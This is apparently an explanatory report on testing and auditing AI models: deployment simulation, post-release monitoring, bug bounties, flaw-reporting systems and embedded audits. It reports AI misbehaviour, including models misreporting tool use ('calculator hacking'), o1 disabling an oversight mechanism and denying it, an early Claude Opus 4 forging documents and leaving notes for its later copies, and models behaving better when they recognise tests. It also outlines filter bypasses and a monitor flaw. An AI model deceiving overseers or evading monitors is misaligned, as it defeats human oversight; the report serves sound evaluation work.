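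The simulation also estimates how common each kind of misbehaviour will be. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts across all the releases had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

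| Misbehaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools shows why the method could be valuable, because OpenAI could have known in advance that the rate would more than triple. But overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score under the rule registered in advance was no better.

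Williams and colleagues explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes a forecast of no change hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate than that forecast in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but in eight of the 11 where it changed by more. Developers most need to forecast these larger changes, but nobody can pick them out before release. A developer who sees a forecast of a large increase has to decide whether the model has changed or the simulation is wrong. Still, the simulation can warn of an increase, which a forecast of no change can never do.

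In six of nine categories, the simulation also did better than rate estimates based on the challenging prompts. The researchers do not treat this as confirmed, because they corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the results. They also corrected a figure that had overstated how well the simulation did compared with assuming no change.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. A perfect simulation would have produced the same rates as real use, but the rates often differed widely, and this mismatch accounted for most of the biggest errors. Differences between people's conversations with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.4 mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main fault was in software, since corrected, that generated replies differently from the live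 product.

### Finding a fault nobody was looking for

The method's main success was detecting calculator hacking, although this was also the behaviour it forecast worst. The behaviour appeared with GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI had not been tracking this. The researchers found it later, when they simulated GPT-5.1's deployment from conversations with GPT-5 and ran an automated audit. If OpenAI had run the same audit before release, it would have known about the problem before any user encountered it.

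This is encouraging but limited evidence that the audit can find new faults. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study, so a less sensitive audit might have found it too. It was also the only new kind of misalignment the researchers knew of in these releases, and their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no others.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. The real rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, while anyone relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far developers can rely on the method as it stands.

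### Forecasts in a real release

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts with some of its models. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had GPT-5.6 Sol replay conversations from GPT-5.5 and estimated, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break OpenAI's harassment policy. It also had GPT-5.5 replay conversations from its own deployment and compared the two simulations, so that faults in the simulation would affect both results.

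Two differences stood out. Disallowed sexual content rose by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed replies about mental health fell by about 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI judged the rate of sexual content low enough to release the model. The evidence for both changes is fairly weak because about one comparison in ten would pass OpenAI's threshold by chance, and OpenAI did not adjust for making several comparisons.

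OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it could not fairly check them because it had since changed the simulation too much. That matters because a main advantage of the method is that anyone with the real rates can test the forecasts afterwards. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks for future system cards.

### Running agents on real tasks with their actions blocked

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A coding agent may read a file, change it, run a test and read the error message, and a single task can involve hundreds of such steps. Letting an unreleased model take those steps on live systems could cause the harm that pre-release testing is meant to prevent.

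Williams and colleagues used another language model to imitate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, and a database of past tool calls and their results. It also had read-only access to some network services. When the agent repeated a call from the original run, the simulator could return the original result, including any temporary failure. This is useful because unexpected failures often lead to misbehaviour.

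To check how realistic the simulations were, the researchers showed a model one real run and one simulated run and asked which was real. The model picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the extra resources and 49.5% of the time with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in these simulations as in its real work, though realistic tools do not guarantee accurate forecasts.

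OpenAI used the same approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, but it flagged Astra more often for searching for login credentials.

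The simulation was less convincing this time. A model asked to pick the real run chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. In 9.6% of Astra's runs, its reasoning also showed signs that it recognised a test, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Astra might have behaved better partly because it suspected a test. When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. That comparison addresses only part of the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

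In ordinary chat, models seem to recognise replayed conversations as tests much less often than they recognise traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real traffic that it wrongly classified as tests. It recognised almost all of the traditional tests.

### What a replay cannot reach

A replay can only find faults that the sampled conversations trigger. OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure anything rarer than about one message in 200,000. Deliberate attacks are a particular problem because the bank's old conversations will not include the letter with hidden instructions unless a fraudster has already sent one. Red teaming is still necessary for these cases.

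Old conversations also contain few examples of new uses. If the bank lets its chatbot open accounts, last month's customers will rarely have asked for this, because they knew it couldn't. A more capable model may also attract different users and harder requests. OpenAI's forecasts were reasonably accurate across several similar models, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that they would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do. Using the most recent conversations may help with gradual changes.

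The method also replaces only one reply. Everything the user wrote earlier was a response to the old model, and nobody knows how that user would have answered the new one. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but they were forecasting the rates of particular faults, not how a person changes over weeks of use. A replay would miss a user who gradually comes to rely on a flattering chatbot, and such harms often develop over long conversations.

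A replay would probably still have helped with GPT-4o, because much of the flattery would have been visible in single replies. But OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process, so its staff would have needed to write a grader for sycophancy or run an audit open-ended enough to detect it. Some faults are also hard to grade without the model's written reasoning, so the same simulation will catch fewer of them if future models reveal less in that reasoning.

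### Public conversations for outsiders

Developers rarely share users' conversations, which makes this kind of test difficult for anyone else. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. The WildChat version correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Tests with WildChat are therefore useful for a rough comparison but not for deciding whether a rate of misbehavior has risen by a fifth.

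WildChat can also reveal faults that are specific to a new model. Sheahan and Carroll found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replies to these conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, though people had written the prompts more than a year before the model existed. An outside researcher with ordinary paid access could run the same test on models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies this way, using 10,000 prompts.

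So far, OpenAI has checked the public version only against its own traffic. WildChat consists of conversations with older ChatGPT models, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check this, because only the developers know the real rates. If other companies published the same comparison for their models, researchers would know how much to trust the public data.

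The bank is in a better position than most outsiders because it has its own customers' conversations. If its supplier offers a new model, the bank could replay last month's conversations before switching, provided it has the right to use them and removes personal details. It would have to simulate the account tools and have enough conversations to see the faults it cares about. But the questions would come from its own customers, unlike those in WildChat or the supplier's tests.

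## Finding flaws after release

Once the bank's new chatbot is live, the bank can see what customers ask each day instead of guessing. Someone still has to notice a bad answer, reproduce it, find and change the part of the system that caused it, and add the case to the next round of tests. The bank learns about flaws in six main ways.

| Channel | What it tends to find first | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
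| Automated monitoring of traffic | Known faults, and changes in how common they are | Private or business conversations, and copies running elsewhere |
| User reports | Faults that annoy or surprise people | Faults that users like or don't notice |
| Bug bounties | Ways round particular safeguards | Anything the rules don't pay for |
| Outside researchers' reports | Flaws that several companies' models share | Systems that researchers cannot reach or are afraid to test |
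| Misuse investigations | Sustained abuse by the same accounts | Attackers who use several services or run their own copy |
| Incident databases | Similar harms at different companies | Harm that never becomes public |

### Watching the traffic

Automated monitoring usually relies on classifiers, models that score each message for a particular kind of content. In ChatGPT, classifiers block some replies. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), when the company detects a user planning to hurt someone else, a small team reviews the conversation and can ban the account. If the threat is serious and imminent, OpenAI may tell the police. The company conceded that some content had not been blocked because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

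False alarms are a problem in live traffic as well as in testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, even a classifier that wrongly flags only one in 1,000 harmless messages would raise about 1,000 false flags per million messages, and at most 500 correct ones.

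Classifiers also count only the faults that someone has defined. To find others, *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then check whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. One user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro and lost all their data when the macro deleted entire rows. Another waited for hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do.

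This search doesn't depend on complaints, and it found some faults that users seemed not to notice. It will tend to miss faults that leave people happy, such as GPT-4o's flattery. It may also reach only a small share of faults. Suppose users' moods worsen in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. The search would then cover about 18% of the conversations with violations.

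Studies of real conversations also miss some of them. Williams and colleagues had no business accounts in their ChatGPT data, so a study like theirs would not find a new fault that appears only in business use, though OpenAI may run other checks on that traffic. In their data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour also varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but a developer cannot assume that a low rate one week will stay low over the next month.

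### From a complaint to a patch

User reports are good at exposing faults that people find odd. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming, but a few months later the habit returned in a more reproducible form and employees began reporting it.

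eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* describes the patch. The system instructions for GPT-5.5 and the coding tool Codex told the model never to mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons and various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

The goblins were harmless, but staff can find and patch serious flaws in the same way. They start with a vague complaint, find something they can count, and decide whether it matters. The quickest patch is a new line in the system prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that changing a system prompt affects a model's output less than further training does. The underlying behavior may therefore remain after the patch and reappear when someone edits the prompt.

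### Paying attackers and catching them

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding specified kinds of flaws. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with new filters on its inputs and outputs. Participants had to get past eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the filters were meant to block. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. Four of them passed all eight levels, one using a single method that worked on every question. Anthropic paid $55,000 in rewards.

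In an earlier private bounty programme, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype without finding a method that worked on every question. On its own, that result might have suggested that the filters were almost unbreakable. The comparison with the later version is imperfect, however, because the prototype also refused too many harmless requests and Anthropic had since loosened it.

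Bounty hunters look for flaws that earn a bounty. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that Google defines four categories of attack through prompts but accepts only three in its reward programme. If the bank's chatbot falsely told a thousand customers that it had blocked their cards, probably nobody would earn a bounty for reporting it, because no attacker got past a safeguard.

Criminals don't report the flaws they use, so developers have to investigate misuse themselves. In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to try to break into about 30 organisations, and succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the group's work. The company noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out its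 extent, banning accounts and notifying the organisations affected.

The attackers had split the job into small tasks that looked harmless and told the model it was helping a security company test its defences. A filter that judges one message at a time can easily miss this, while an investigator who looks at everything an account has done is more likely to notice the pattern. Anthropic's monitoring detected the attack in live use, but only after some of the break-ins had happened. Such reports count only the attackers a developer caught, so they cannot show how many escaped detection. If a group runs a downloaded model on its own computers, that model's developer has no accounts to investigate.

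### Reports that reach one company

Someone who finds a flaw in several companies' models may have to report it several times. For their FLARE-AI proposal, published in June 2026, Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know the developers had reporting channels.

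The forms ranged from seven fields, in OpenAI's bounty programme, to 53, in one from the research organisation MITRE. Short forms are easier to complete but often leave out what a developer needs to reproduce the fault. Most forms had a field for the model's name but no separate field for its version or how the person was using it. That matters because the same model can behave differently in a chatbot and in a coding tool. Only two had a field for whether the flaw was already public, which affects how urgently it needs fixing.

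Eight of the 12 systems coordinate with other organisations in some way, but there was little evidence that developers publish reports or pass them to competitors. Attacks often transfer between models, as they did in Gray Swan's competition, so reporting a flaw to only one developer may leave other developers' models vulnerable.

FLARE-AI replaces the separate forms with one. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30. FLARE-AI then produces a file that other software can read, and the reporter chooses which developers, security agencies and databases receive it. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report unless the reporter sends it.

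Longpre and colleagues developed FLARE-AI with advice from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several of the organisations that would receive reports, some of which have committed to connecting their systems to it. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting flaws they had already found. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Its single form saves reporters time, but each company still has to read the report and decide whether to act.

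Incident databases collect reports of harm, often from news coverage. They can show that chatbots from three companies have failed in the same way, which none of the companies could learn from its own traffic. But if a bank's chatbot leaks a customer's account details and the bank quietly compensates the customer, the case may never reach a database.

### Why a researcher might keep quiet

Testing a safeguard usually means trying to break it, and developers' terms of service often forbid that. A researcher who reports a flaw may therefore be admitting to a breach of contract. The developer could suspend the account the researcher's work depends on. In the United States, the researcher might also worry about laws on computer intrusion and bypassing technical protections.

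A safe harbour is a promise not to punish research done in good faith. In 2024 Longpre and other researchers proposed that AI developers make two such promises to researchers who follow agreed rules, such as reporting flaws responsibly and respecting users' privacy. Developers would not take legal action against these researchers and would protect them from losing their accounts. The second promise matters because a company can close an account in minutes without going to court.

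Without these promises, researchers bear the risk while most of the benefit goes to other people. Even a small chance of losing access may make someone drop a project or choose a safer one. Anonymous reporting would help, but only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow it. Nobody can count the findings researchers kept to themselves or the tests they never ran. The number of missing reports is therefore hard to estimate, and the argument for these promises rests mainly on researchers' incentives.

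Developers reasonably worry that a criminal caught attacking their systems will claim to be a researcher. They can address much of this by setting conditions, such as protecting only people who take no more data than they need and report promptly. A company's promise does not bind prosecutors or the other companies whose software makes up the bank's chatbot. Possessing child sexual abuse material can be a crime, even as evidence, so FLARE-AI directs reporters to the appropriate authorities instead of accepting the report.

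Researchers who download an open-weight model can attack their own copy without the risk of losing an account, though what they learn may not apply to a commercial product built on the model.

### Safeguards that weakened in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a flaw that tests with short exchanges are likely to miss. It wrote that its safeguards worked more reliably in short conversations and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but after many messages it might give an answer that violated OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said it had learned this "over time" but gave no date.

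Long conversations are riskier than short ones even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe and the failures are independent, a conversation with 300 replies has about a 26% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. If the chance per reply instead rises steadily from 0.1% to 1% over the conversation, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 81%. Testing with only one question per conversation would give a failure rate of 0.1% in both cases.

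OpenAI had begun changing its tests before the acknowledgement. Its *GPT-5 System Card*, published on 7 August, reported that recent models were nearly perfect on the standard set of harmful requests, so the set was no longer useful for measuring progress. OpenAI added a harder set based on multi-turn conversations like those in real use.

It is disputed what OpenAI knew earlier and whether long conversations were the main problem. On the day of OpenAI's acknowledgement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that GPT-4o scored 100% on a single-question test about self-harm instructions but 73.5% on the newer set of conversations. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely with isolated questions. However, OpenAI deliberately made the newer set harder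 in general, so the length of the conversations may explain only part of the drop.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that its systems never stopped a conversation. They say flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If so, the monitoring detected many of the messages, but nothing happened in response. Detection also failed at least once, according to the complaint, when a photograph he sent on the day he died received a self-harm score of 0%.

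OpenAI disputes the Raines' account. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it said the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it. The number of referrals does not settle whether the safeguards failed, because ChatGPT could have given dangerous replies at other times.

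The plaintiffs call the explanation about long conversations a distraction. They allege that the real cause was OpenAI's decision in May 2024 that ChatGPT should stay in conversations about self-harm instead of refusing to discuss it, as an earlier rule required. They also say ChatGPT often gave no warning even in a first exchange. If they are right, short tests could have caught some of the failures, provided graders had counted replies without a warning as failures.

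The courts have not settled these questions. OpenAI says a California court has brought a number of similar cases together in one proceeding, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* describes families still pursuing their claims in December 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued the company in October 2026.

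By October 2025, OpenAI had updated GPT-5 and added tests for mental health emergencies and emotional reliance. It also ran the new tests on the August version, and those results show what it could have found before launch. The scores are the share of replies that passed.

| Test | Available when the August version launched | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | No | 27.3% | 92.6% |
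| Emotional reliance | No | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm instructions | Yes | 80.5% | 89.0% |
| Self-harm intent | Yes | 87.4% | 93.3% |

The two largest faults were in the areas OpenAI had not been testing. The tests were deliberately difficult, so their scores do not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, and they may exaggerate the improvement. Failures on the mental health test fell by about 90%, while OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real traffic. Even that estimate depends on what counts as a good reply, and the clinicians OpenAI consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

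OpenAI also built a set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable on them. Before launching GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the model, so testing before release now covered a flaw that had emerged in public use. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant gave safer responses in suicide and self-harm cases when it received short summaries of earlier safety concerns, but the company still described risk that becomes clear only over time as a difficult, long-term challenge.

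### The case for learning by release

Some developers argue that release is the best test. Sheahan argues more modestly that some failures appear only when a model is exposed to the full range of real use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further at a conference in April 2025. The *First Amended Complaint* quotes him as saying that developers learn to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low".

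The argument for finding flaws after release is good if the harm is small and reversible, the developer detects it quickly, and the fix reaches every copy of the model. Each condition holds for only some flaws.

Most bad replies do little lasting harm. A user can ignore a mention of a goblin, and a bank can apologise for a confusing answer about mortgages. But a user whose macro deleted their data may not get it back, and nobody can take back account details once a fraudster has them. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or 150,000 in every 100 million, so even a small failure rate among them could be very serious. Altman himself said that the stakes increase as AI improves, so the argument for releasing early models does not necessarily apply to later ones.

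Developers find flaws quickly when many users can see and describe them. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery within days. It did not publicly acknowledge that safeguards weakened in long conversations until 15 months after launching GPT-4o in May 2024. Developers learn from the evidence that release produces only if somebody examines it. OpenAI, for example, missed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 until its researchers went looking.

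A fix can reach every user when the developer runs the model itself. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o, for example, and now redirects some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. But a business that has tied its product to an older version may have to switch versions before it benefits. A filter added to ChatGPT also doesn't protect users of a competitor's chatbot with the same weakness.

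A developer cannot recall open weights, so a flaw found after release remains in every copy that nobody updates. Users' reports may still help the developer improve its next model.

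## Third-party audits

Outsiders who report flaws in a released chatbot have usually studied only the product on sale. In a third-party audit, the developer gives an outside body more access, often before release. The auditor's findings depend on how much access the developer gives, and the public may not see all of them if the auditor can't publish freely.

### What outsiders add

Outside testers bring skills that a developer may lack. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside evaluations of its models have included a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and METR's measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. Government institutes can also draw on national-security expertise that few companies have.

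Outside auditors also have no stake in the launch. When OpenAI's expert testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, they were doubting a product their own employer wanted to release. An auditor can raise the same doubt at less personal risk, but usually can't stop the launch, so the decision stays with the managers who planned it.

The third benefit is credibility. Developers base some safety decisions on information they won't publish, such as training details. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants outside evaluators to read such material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. An outsider can also compare companies that would not show their records to one another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company shared its most capable internal models, their raw reasoning, and private information about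 how it used and monitored AI.

An auditor who reruns tests like the developer's tends to miss the same flaws. Checking the developer's method is sometimes more useful than repeating the test. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few outside bodies had the resources to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked assessors to criticise the experiment instead. It changed the fine-tuning in response to some of their suggestions and explained why it rejected the others.

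### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as its activations. White-box access adds the weights and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access gives the auditor information about how the company developed and deployed the model.

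In practice, developers grant access in smaller steps. The table applies them to the bank's chatbot.

| Access | What it adds | What an auditor might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product's replies | A hidden instruction in a letter can extract account details |
| Early interface | The same replies before launch | The same flaw, in time to delay the launch |
| Version without safeguards | What the model does when nothing stops it | How convincing a fraudulent letter it could write if the filters failed |
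| Reasoning traces | The model's written reasoning | It had seen that the card was still active when it said the card was blocked |
| Internals | Activations, weights and fine-tuning | It recognises tests without mentioning them |
| Company records and staff | Training data, monitoring, incident reports, interviews | The bank already knew about the false claims |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the system itself and lets an auditor test the whole system without understanding its workings. The paper also claims that black-box results will match how the system behaves in practice, but this is now doubtful because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

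Models may also recognise testers. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, reported that models behaved differently depending on whom they believed they were talking to. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when they thought the user worked at an AI company. An auditor using an employee's account might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does.

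Early access lets a developer act on findings before launch, but that access can be limited. Evaluators told Axios that they often share a single interface with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. If the limit is 1,000 prompts a day, five days of testing without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.06% on the flaw's frequency. Three weeks without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.014%.

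Without reasoning traces, an auditor may see what a model did but not why. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, the model disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then denied it. Apollo could not read o1's reasoning, so it asked the model for a summary. OpenAI warned in the o1 system card that these summaries might not be faithful, and a model that has just lied about what it did cannot be relied on to explain why. By the time of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI was letting several outside organisations read the reasoning directly.

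Access to company records matters most for risks that arise before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on a company's controls and procedures as on the model itself. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the launch candidates. But assessors can't tell from a checkpoint whether anyone reads the alerts from the company's monitors.

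### Flaws that outsiders found

In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

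This case shows why it helps for auditors to have different skills from the developer's. OpenAI's engineers had assessed the software flaws separately from the model's vulnerability to hidden instructions, while CAISI's team included people who worked on both.

The UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, it attacked the protections for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI gave it models that did not refuse requests, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the monitor that checked conversations.

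Both institutes also tested the filters that Anthropic was building for its Claude models. They found that a harmful request could get past the filters if it came with a note falsely claiming that a person had already reviewed the content. They also disguised whole conversations in a code the filters did not recognise. Anthropic patched the first flaw. It redesigned part of its safeguards in response to the second, because a patch would have stopped only one version of the attack. The companies published these accounts themselves in September 2025, so they probably left out embarrassing findings and flaws they had not yet fixed.

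Apollo's best-known assessment was of an early version of Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in May 2025. In tests that gave the early version a strong goal, it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading malware. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally.

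Anthropic may not have missed the problem. It wrote in its system card that Apollo's results largely matched what its own staff had seen in similar early versions, which were too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic changed the training and reported large improvements, but it did not ask Apollo to test the final model, so the audit gave the public independent evidence that the problem existed but not that it was fixed.

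In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a leading AI developer, meaning one in which outside staff work inside the company with access to internal material. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that nobody could have found through an interface. In one, changing a single setting made the monitoring software misclassify an agent's traffic, so that it was much less likely to check what the agent did.

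### Audits that found little or came up short

A clean audit can be hard to interpret. Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and saw less deception than in earlier models, but the model often wrote that it was probably being tested. Apollo said it could not rule out that this awareness partly explained the good behaviour.

An audit can also be sound but too narrow. METR began its work on Anthropic's monitors two months after the first of the company's security incidents, which came to light only in July. METR was testing a subset of the monitors, not reviewing past tests, so it is unfair to say it failed. But its work was not a general check on Anthropic's internal safety.

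METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face breach was incomplete in another way. Charnock and colleagues explain that the investigators could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. When the first set of transcripts was inadequate, they could request a fuller one, which a remote tester might have found harder.

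That investigation covered a single incident. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that from late August, new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two.

### OpenAI's embedded assessments

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to that of the company's own risk teams. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access".

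OpenAI's earlier terms had been much stricter. Contract excerpts it published in November 2025 required assessors to get its written approval before publishing their work, and treated everything an unreleased model produced as confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but a company with that power has an incentive to find inaccuracies in critical reports.

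Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted them to examine its "safety cases", structured arguments that the risks of an activity are under control. Assessors would check whether the evidence was sound and whether staff had followed the conditions. Companies would get time to fix a flaw before publication. This delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but it can also hold back bad news until after a launch.

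On 16 November the company named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far; a further test of its monitors is planned | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
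| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar faults | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from Transluce, gives the fullest description of the conditions. Transluce's staff get access to a handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many old transcripts and safety-case documents. At least one of the models is for internal use only. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

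Transluce controls what its report says, but OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

If Transluce found that an internal-only model showed signs of the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach, it could report this to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not to the public. The committee will receive the unredacted findings.

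Transluce has some protection against OpenAI quietly restricting its audit. It can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives or directly to that committee, and it can state publicly which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Readers can use it to see which conditions an audit met, but it does not oblige developers to grant any of them.

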